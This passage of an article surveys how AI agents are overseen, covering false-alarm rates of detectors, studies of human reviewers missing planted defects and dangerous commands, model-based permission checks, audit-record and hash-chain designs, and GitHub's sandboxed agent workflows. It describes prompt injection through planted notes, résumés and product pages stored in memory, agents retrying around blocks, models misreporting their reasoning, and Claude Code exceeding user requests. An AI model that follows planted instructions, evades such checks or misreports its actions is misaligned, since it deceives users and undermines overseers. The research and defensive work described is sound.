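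The best hospital result implies about ten false alarms in 300 normal runs, a rate of 3.3%. If one run in 10,000 were bad, only about one alert in 350 would be real. But if one run in 100 were bad, about half the alerts from a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be real. An agent that reads strangers' text on a well-known project may attract that many attempts.

The volume of work matters too. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a project that labels 20 issues a day would get one false alarm every five days, which a maintainer could easily check. But if one run in 10,000 is an attack, the maintainer would see about a hundred false alarms before the first attack, and might have stopped reading them by then.

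### Narrow automation and agents

When automation is narrow and repetitive, checks on it can have very low false positive rates. Cloudflare's program produced about 105,000 feature files a year, so a check on their size with a false positive rate of 0.001% would raise about one false alarm a year. Engineers can work out the normal range of file sizes from the program's purpose, without collecting examples, and can do the same for a rule about which files Dependabot may touch.

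For an agent, they have to estimate the range from past runs that differ from one another. If they set it narrowly, harmless runs like the third citation check raise alerts. If they widen it to allow those runs, an attack that adds a single connection also goes undetected. Validating a learned detector also takes a lot of data. To be reasonably sure of a false alarm rate of at most 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 normal runs without a false alarm. When the provider updates the model, normal behavior may change, and some of this work would have to be redone.

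Fixed prohibitions may therefore suit agents better. A rule against reading private keys applies regardless of how many searches a run makes or in what order. None of the differences among the three citation runs would break it, and it stays valid when the model changes. The rule also catches the uploaded key in the script example, which a comparison of whole runs would probably miss.

This advantage depends on choosing actions that no legitimate run needs. A rule against contacting unlisted hosts is weaker because legitimate runs may need some of those hosts. The guidance for the citation task names Crossref, Google Scholar and PubMed, but all three runs also contacted OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. If the list of permitted hosts had come from that guidance, every run would have raised an alert, although none was malicious. Adding more hosts stops the false alarms but gives an attacker more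 places to send data. For an agent that works on GitHub, the list has to include GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

Prohibitions also miss harm done through permitted actions, like the backdoor in the project's settings. The inflated refund in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would not break any rule about files or hosts, and neither would a wrong label on an issue. A company can limit refunds in advance, but for many changes to code or text, someone has to read the change to see that it is wrong.

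## What human reviewers catch in an agent's work

Many errors in code or text break no fixed rule, so organisations rely on people to find them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depend mainly on human evaluation. Merge records don't show what reviewers noticed, so several teams in 2026 planted errors and counted how many the reviewers found.

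### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the function for each task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on new examples, or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automated checks before they handed it over. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

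The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant got two correct functions, two that visibly failed the checks, and two that passed despite a "silent" defect. One task was to add up a member's charges and refunds, and the silently defective version ignored the refunds. Trying a charge with an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

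Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for unresolved defects as for resolved ones, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the code is right.

Time was a better sign of whether participants had resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, which people who noticed nothing didn't have to make. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they resolved the defect, which would fit closer reading.

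Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The 43 unresolved cases divide as follows.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

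In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested a specific requirement. An organisation that counts test runs or comments as evidence of review would have accepted most of these cases as reviewed.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "<=" instead of "<". The rate also rose with skill, from 17% of the silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

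A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Feedback had a clearer effect. After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often than before, but more of their checks tested something relevant.

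### Following an agent step by step

Reviewers might do better if they could watch the work as it happened. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent called Pista. Whenever Pista changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps, it pauses, explains what it did, shows the formula, and lets the user correct that step. The comparison agent was the same system without these features. It made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. Sixteen people used both agents on two financial tasks with five requirements each.

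| Average per session | Step by step | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the participant's explanation of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |

The difference in the explanations is statistically significant (p = 0.015), though participants may partly have repeated explanations that Pista had just shown them. The evidence on detection is weaker, because Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for it and their count includes problems that Pista pointed out. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good. One participant trusted Pista more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could cancel some of the benefit.

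When a single formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula instead of marking 500 separate changes, a design that may be useful elsewhere. The agent has written a small piece of deterministic automation, so a person who reads the formula once has checked the logic behind every cell.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also found that a better display had mixed effects. They redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user, and 12 people found errors faster with the new version. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old version. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier test, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed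 it, although the browser showed only two.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Such an approval rate can't by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and nothing else approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves everything approves 100%. Real users approve less than both, presumably because they also turn down harmless commands they don't want. Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to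 disagree with.

The rate also leaves out every command that ran without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. People also supervise by interrupting the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often but approve fewer individual steps.

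To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since those who approve without reading get through more requests.

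Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where deleting a file would not have harmed them, and people may well be more careful with their own code. Even so, reviewers could triple the 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

### Inattention is older than agents

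Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes her on the two tasks left to an operator, monitoring and taking over.

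According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers use the term "complacency" when people monitor a system less often than they should and therefore miss its failures. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and it affects experts as well as beginners. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. Determination alone is unlikely to solve this, because several studies show that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper about pilots and other operators.

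The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this research, as does the programming study, in which caution faded after one correct task. Neither result depends on an agent having done the work. A tired reviewer would probably also miss a wrong "<=" in code written by a person, or a bad version number in the fortieth Dependabot pull request of the week.

No published experiment seems to have compared people auditing fixed automation with people auditing an agent on the same job. Both versions in the spreadsheet study were agents, and the programming study had no group that reviewed a script's work. A fair comparison would have one group review a script's work and another review an agent's work on the same job, with the same number of planted errors, and would let the first group read the script's rules. For now, only argument and indirect evidence support the claim that agents are harder for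 people to audit.

### What content-dependence adds

A reviewer who has read the keyword rule and then stops checking its labels takes a small, fairly constant risk. An agent's record on the last thousand issues is a less reliable guide to the next one, because the author of that issue may have written it to mislead the agent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar danger in medicine, without an attacker. A learned system that is usually reliable may continue confidently when given a kind of input it has not seen before, and a busy clinician may not question it.

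Errors by a fixed rule also tend to share a cause. Suppose a rule and an agent each mislabel 50 of 1,000 issues, and a maintainer checks 50 labels from each at random. The maintainer has about a 93% chance of finding at least one error in either set. If all the rule's errors come from one bad pattern, the maintainer can then fix the pattern and correct all 50 labels. The agent's errors may have nothing in common, and in that case the maintainer would find two or three on average and miss the rest.

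The evidence a reviewer needs may also be in the agent's earlier actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

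In one study, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 permission requests, half of them unsafe. The study tested four versions of the request, with 20 volunteers for each version.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
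| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it reduced approvals of violations by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With the full log, people approved 10 of 40 violations that were visible in the request itself and 29 of 80 that were visible only in its relation to earlier steps. These groups are small, but they come closest to measuring the extra difficulty of the second kind. The organised version gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 with each.

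Reading the evidence also takes time. At 100 requests a day, a user would spend about 27 minutes on the short descriptions or about 64 on the full logs. The volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. With the short description, they stopped 45% of the unsafe ones, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers stopped when one bad request came up among many ordinary ones. The studies differ in other ways, but research on complacency would predict a gap in this direction.

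The evidence a reviewer needs can also be spread across systems when the automation is fixed. At Cloudflare, a reviewer of the permission change needed to know about a query in another system. But that connection already existed when colleagues could have reviewed the change, so somebody could have traced it once and written it down. The link between the vendor's note and the invoice file, by contrast, formed during the agent's run.

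An agent can also write reassuring messages to its user, which the keyword rule cannot, and an attacker who controls the agent can influence what it writes. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that attackers had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé. Fewer than one in ten noticed. Some technical experts did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content.

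### Another model as the reviewer

Some participants in the programming study asked the agent to check its own code or write tests for it. This is a simple form of a common proposal to have another model review changes instead of people, since a model can read every change without getting tired. But tests from the same agent may repeat its misunderstanding of the task, and the participant still has to know what the tests leave out.

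Many projects use separate review bots. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from a collection of AI-generated code on GitHub. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 requests that only bots commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that bots should assist human reviewers, not replace them.

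These figures are poor evidence for that advice, though it may be right. Merge rates don't count the defects reviewers find, and a reviewer who correctly blocks bad code lowers the merge rate. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Maintainers tend to comment on requests they care about, so a request with only a bot's comments may be one that nobody wanted. Consistent with this, 19.9% of requests reviewed only by bots were still open, compared with 10.0% of those reviewed only by people.

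The "review agents" also include security scanners. GitHub's scanner commented on 36 of the 98 bot-only requests that closed without merging, so the results don't describe language models alone. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for many of these closures. They measured usefulness partly by looking for keywords, such as those for crashes and security flaws. By that measure, in 59 of the 98 requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful. But they didn't measure the comments on merged requests, which may have been just as noisy.

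Anthropic's automated check provides stronger evidence for model reviewers. Its model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the check directly. After a block, the agent usually tries another way to do the task, so a false alarm often leads to a retry without taking up a person's time.

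The testers would have caught few of the dangerous commands that the check missed. It let 116 through, and the testers had rejected only six of those. People might do better if they saw only the few cases the check was unsure about, but the experiment didn't test that.

In earlier trials, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond the user's request, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

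A model reviewer also depends on what it can see. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of judging whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. A language model that read the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots agreed with human judges on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that ran fixed checks on the state of the software afterwards agreed with them on 113. However, someone has to write those checks for each kind of task, and a comment like the one GitHub's labelling agent posts has no single correct state to check against.

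## What a record must contain: the Auditable Agents framework

When reviewers miss an error, someone has to reconstruct what the agent did from an audit record, the stored evidence of the run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a record must contain, using the example of a company's email agent. The agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts a message and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible.

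### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule, r is the responsible person or component, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each element depends on one condition.

Actions must be recoverable, meaning that someone can reconstruct them from the record. If a log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the rows it returned, it covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable. Nian and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of relevant actions in the record and the share of necessary details in each entry.

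The record must also cover the whole run, including retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the text, and an employee approved the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the email that went out, the run looks routine. If the log also includes the blocked email, the change and the approval, an auditor could ask whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

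Policy must be checkable, meaning that a program can decide from the record whether the run obeyed a rule. The framework limits this to structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and excludes rules that depend on the meaning of a text, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. This gap is serious because the complaint in the example is about what the email said.

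A record must make it possible to trace responsibility along the whole chain, from the user through the agent and its tools to any outside service. If one agent passes a task to another, and the second agent's add-on fetches private data, a log of the final request shows that the add-on made it, but not who asked for it to be made.

Finally, the evidence needs protection. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

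Each condition can fail while the other four hold, which is a good reason to keep them separate. Nian and colleagues acknowledge they have no formal proof that five are enough, and they don't say how complete a record has to be in practice.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

A rule can have three outcomes under the framework: comply, violate or undecidable, written ⊥. Let F be the set of fields that rule π needs and L the audit record. The central proposition is:

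if some field f in F is missing from every relevant entry in L, then π(L) = ⊥

Deciding whether the rule was followed requires every field in F, and the record lacks one of them, f, so the record can't be used to decide it. Suppose an employee must approve each email, and the log has fields for the time, recipient and text but none for approvals. However many entries the log has, nobody can tell from it whether anyone approved an email.

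Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it depends on which fields count as needed. If the rule required approval only for emails with customer data, an auditor could clear an email without such data even if the log had no approval field. The log also needs an approval field for each email that requires approval, because an approval recorded for one email does not show that the next was approved.

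A checking program may still return a verdict when the record lacks the evidence it needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed stored runs from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt injection tests, through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The rules required an approval before any risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The stored runs contained no approvals, so the program treated every risky action as unapproved. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. On banking tasks, where moving money is normal, it flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

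The approval rule had in effect become a list of risky actions, and a keyword search would have given the same results. A program that reported "undecidable" would have been less misleading. Organisations can avoid the problem by writing their rules first, then checking that the log has a field for everything mentioned in the rules.

### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group built.

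One is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), reads code and settings without running them. For example, it follows a value from a tool's input to an operation that executes code, but only within a single function. On the researchers' own test set, which contains 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms.

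The 617 findings are weak evidence about records because they are possible security flaws, not missing log fields. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that such a scan can't establish whether a flaw can be triggered in a real run. Many of the findings may also be false alarms. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its plug-ins by design, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Nian and colleagues describe the scan as indirect evidence, reasoning that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

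*Auditable Agents* also reports that checking and recording each tool call before it runs adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured this in *AEGIS* by timing 1,000 calls in a local installation of a program they built to sit between an agent and its tools. The program searches each call's arguments for suspicious patterns, applies the company's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A model typically takes at least a second to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay, though a call held for review can wait up to five minutes.

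Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or storing the record among the timed steps, so the 8.3 milliseconds is mainly checking time. Recording probably adds little, since Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per event for a recorder with tamper protection. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers had selected. It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 ordinary calls, all of them database queries with a harmless "or" condition.

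The remaining experiments test what an auditor can recover from a text written by several agents when the logs are gone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the text, calculates which key fits best at each position, and marks where that key changes. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent.

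The hidden signals worked less well for finding the agent responsible for a failure. Three methods of analysis identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcript included names, and in at most 4% when it didn't. Adding the signals to transcripts without names raised this to between 22% and 24%. The approach only works if the agents add the signal, and nobody tested it against an attacker who tries to remove or forge the signal. For the email agent, the signal could help show which agent wrote the message, but not what the agent had read or whether anyone had approved the message.

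Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system. Their evidence makes it plausible that companies can afford to keep good records, but it doesn't show that the five conditions lead auditors to the right verdict.

### What long runs lose

When an agent works for hours or across several sessions, not everything it has read stays in the model's context. The software around the model, often called the harness, summarises old messages, saves notes to a permanent memory and restores earlier states after errors. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* how these steps can separate an action from the input that caused it.

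Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summarising kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If a user says "don't email anyone outside the company" and the summary omits it, the model no longer has that instruction when it writes the email. The log of that step would also lack the instruction, so a reviewer reading only that log could not tell that the user had forbidden emails to outsiders.

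Memory can hide where a text came from. Auditable Agents cites another study in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. A log that covers only the later session would begin with what looks like the agent's own note. Merging old notes makes this worse, because the merged version often keeps a claim but loses the source's limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

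The record must also count how many times each approval is used, because an agent that restarts after a crash may use a single approval several times. Restoring the files may not restore the model's state, because the server may still hold calculations from the abandoned steps. In one study, these leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

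Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the stored history, the permanent memory and the outside world. Each record holds:

- the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the hash of the previous record;
- who acted, for whom, under which permission or approval, and how often that approval has been used;
- identifiers, hashes, and trust and sensitivity labels for the text that went in;
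- the same for the text that came out, with pointers to full copies;
- the checks that ran, their results, and the user's constraints still in force;
- for actions and restorations, the identifiers of the saved files, history and memory, and of the server's stored calculations.

An auditor could use these fields to trace a bad email back through the memory entry to the web page, and to see which summary had dropped the user's constraint.

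The records were tested on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other 120 contained deliberate faults of six kinds, such as a constraint lost in a summary or an approval reused after a restoration.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
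| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link each text to its source, the share of faulty steps they could identify fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. This agrees with the proposition about missing fields, but it also means the comparison was rather one-sided. They chose the faults and designed the records to reveal faults of those kinds, while the simpler logs lacked the necessary fields from the start. The test shows that the records work as designed, but how often they would explain an unplanned failure is still unknown. Shah and Kathrotia say that live systems need broader testing.

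### A script's log entry beside an agent's

Suppose a company sends reminders about unpaid invoices every morning. A scheduled script selects invoices more than 30 days overdue and fills in a template. An agent could do the same job by reading the customer's recent emails and writing a personal message. The entries below are invented, but the fields recorded for the agent largely follow those proposed by Bindschaedler and colleagues and by Shah and Kathrotia.

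| | Scheduled script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 December, 06:00, on schedule, from the billing account | The same, plus the employee for whom the agent acts |
| Software | Script version 41 | Instructions version 12, exact model version and settings, harness version, list of tools |
| Text read | Invoice 4471: £310, 34 days overdue, customer's address | Full text of the invoice record, three customer emails and a staff note, each with its source, time and hash |
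| Actions | Reminder sent, with the mail server's reply | Every tool call in order, with its arguments and result, including the full email |
| Refused attempts | None, apart from delivery errors | 06:02: rule 7 blocked an email with the whole account history attached |
| Approvals | The pull request for version 41 | The pull request for the instructions, plus the employee who approved the second email at 08:15 and the text they saw |
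| Tamper protection | Hash of the previous entry, if the company needs it | Hash of the previous entry |

The script's entry can leave out the email because version 41 and the invoice data determine every word of it. The entry needs the values the script read, not just the invoice number, because someone may correct the invoice later. At Cloudflare, an unchanged query returned different rows after a permission change, so the query alone would not have explained the bad file. If several copies of a script run at once, as at AWS, the record also needs the order of their steps.

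The agent could write many different emails from the same instructions and invoice, so the record has to contain the one it sent. The company also needs the exact text of the customer's emails, since any sentence in them may have influenced what the agent wrote. It needs the model version too, because a provider can replace a model while the company's files stay the same.

The harness itself has to record the source of each text. Kekatos and colleagues used rules to check where information such as a payee had come from. A single line planted in the run defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. They closed this gap by accepting a source only if it matched the lookup that had produced the information.

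Bindschaedler and colleagues record the model's proposed call separately from the command that ran, which helps when a check blocks or changes a call. Even the command may not show everything a program did, so a company might add a recorder outside the agent, such as AgentSpy.

### Why the agent's reasons are not in the table

A record should not store an agent's explanation for sending an email, or the reasoning in its trajectory, as the cause of the action. Both are text from the same model, produced from the same context, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A planted instruction that influenced the email may also have influenced the explanation.

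Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder. They note that its form varies between providers and versions, that it can contain private material, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. Excluding it seems too strict for an internal investigation, where investigators can use the reasoning to decide which document to examine first. A company could keep it as a lead, clearly marked as the model's own account.

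According to a commentary in Infosecurity Magazine, companies should record whether each input influenced an agent's decision, but a log can show only that the input was in the agent's context. Investigators can test its influence by rerunning the step with and without it, as in the example of the Cline issue title. They need the exact text, instructions, settings and model version to do this, which is a practical reason to store them.

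### Hash chaining

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from any piece of data. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

eᵢ is the content of entry i, and H is the calculation that produces the hash. If someone changes "blocked" to "allowed" in entry 2, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 3, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

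The method can't detect a change to the last entry because no entry follows it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and the chain revealed every change except the one at the end. They caught that one too by storing a separate fingerprint for each completed batch of events.

A person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. The altered log is still internally consistent, so the company has to keep a recent hash where that person can't alter it. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider storage that can't be rewritten sufficient. For disputes between companies that share no trusted third party, they publish the hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

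A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the recorder never received. If the agent sends an email by a route that bypasses the recorder, the chain has no entry for the email but remains intact. An attacker who takes over the recorder can also add false entries with valid hashes, so the chain protects only entries written before the takeover.

### Storage, reading, privacy and secrets

The records are small, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, so a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte of records, in addition to the full texts.

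An agent sends its whole growing conversation to the model at each step, so a company that saves every request in full stores the same text repeatedly. It can avoid this by storing each text once and referring to it by its hash. If each of n steps adds k bytes, saving every request in full takes k·n(n + 1)/2 bytes, while saving each piece once takes k·n. For 1,000 steps of 4 kilobytes, that is about 2 gigabytes compared with 4 megabytes. Screenshots still take a lot of space, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes or more for 1,000 transfers.

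Somebody also has to read the material. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that after an incident in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, outside investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Separate fields make the search easier. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. The researchers had planted the failure and written the queries, so investigators who don't know what to look for would do less well.

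A complete record is also a new collection of sensitive data. The invoice agent's log would contain customers' emails, staff notes and account details. If a tool returned a password, anyone with access to the log could read the password and use it. Reviewers can usually tell which credential the agent used from an identifier alone, so the harness can remove the secret value before it writes the entry.

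Hashing personal data doesn't necessarily hide it. Someone with a list of customer addresses can hash each one and look for a match in the log. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and encrypted or restricted storage for the full texts.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so that a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. To delete an event, the company can't just destroy that event's key, because the software can derive it again from a key shared by the whole batch. The company has to destroy or replace the shared key as well. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies data protection law.

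Nian and colleagues do not resolve the conflict between full records and data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. It is difficult to resolve because, according to their own proposition, deleting a field has the same effect on a later audit as never recording it. If the company deletes the text of its emails after 90 days but keeps the hashes, it can still confirm that a copy supplied by a customer is genuine. Without such a copy, it can no longer check any rule that depends on what the email said. One compromise is to keep full texts longer for agents that move money or contact customers than for those that only summarise public documents. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a similar distinction in how much companies log.

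## Two designs that limit what a reader of untrusted text can do

Reviewers can use an audit record to explain a bad email only after the agent has sent it, but engineers can also limit in advance what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind GitHub's labelling agent, the agent only proposes changes, and separate jobs check and apply them. In CaMeL, a research design from 2025, a model writes the steps of a task as a program before any model reads outside text. Both designs are based on the assumption that planted text will sometimes deceive a model.

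### One run of a GitHub agentic workflow

GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of the system on 11 June 2026. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the full release to 28 October.

Maintainers write the settings and the English instructions in one text file. A compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow file, the "lock file", which colleagues can review in the repository. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler also rejects risky settings. In strict mode, the default, it doesn't allow write permission for the agent or wildcards in the list of websites the agent may contact. It also ties each ready-made component to one exact version, so the component's publisher can't later change what the workflow runs.

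When someone opens an issue, the run goes through these stages:

1. One job checks whether this person may start the workflow. Another checks the lock file and cleans the issue's text by disabling mentions of users, converting HTML tags and removing links to unlisted websites.
2. The agent reads the issue and the code, and proposes changes.
3. A separate job looks for threats in the proposals.
4. Further jobs, which have write permission, filter the proposals and apply those that pass.
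5. A last job writes a summary.

The cleaning in stage 1 doesn't remove instructions in plain English, so the agent may still follow one. GitHub designed stage 2 assuming that the agent will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and can read from GitHub but not write to it. It has no passwords or keys. One program outside the container holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests, and another, the tool gateway, holds the credentials for its tools. A firewall blocks every website not on the list. An attacker who gets code running in the container may still be able to use the model at the project's expense, but can't steal the key.

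The agent has a tool for each kind of change the maintainers allow, such as "create pull request". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), when the agent calls a tool, the program behind it checks that the request has the right fields, adds it as a line to a file, and returns "success". Nothing has changed on GitHub yet. The agent's trajectory can therefore record success for a pull request that a later job rejects, so investigators have to compare it with the log of the job that writes to GitHub.

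That job starts after the agent has stopped and the threat check has passed. It goes through the file in a fixed order:

- check the fields of each proposal,
- count the proposals of each type against the limit,
- remove unsafe content from the text,
- remove links to websites that are not on the list, if the maintainers have set one,
- check that the target repository is allowed,
- fill in references to items that this run creates,
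- send the request to GitHub.

These are ordinary programs, so the same file and settings always give the same result. A proposal that fails any check never reaches GitHub. Each job has only the permissions it needs, so the one that posts comments can't change code. If the agent exceeds a limit, the job rejects the whole batch, so a hostile issue could block three useful pull requests by getting the agent to propose a fourth.

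### An agent with three pull requests

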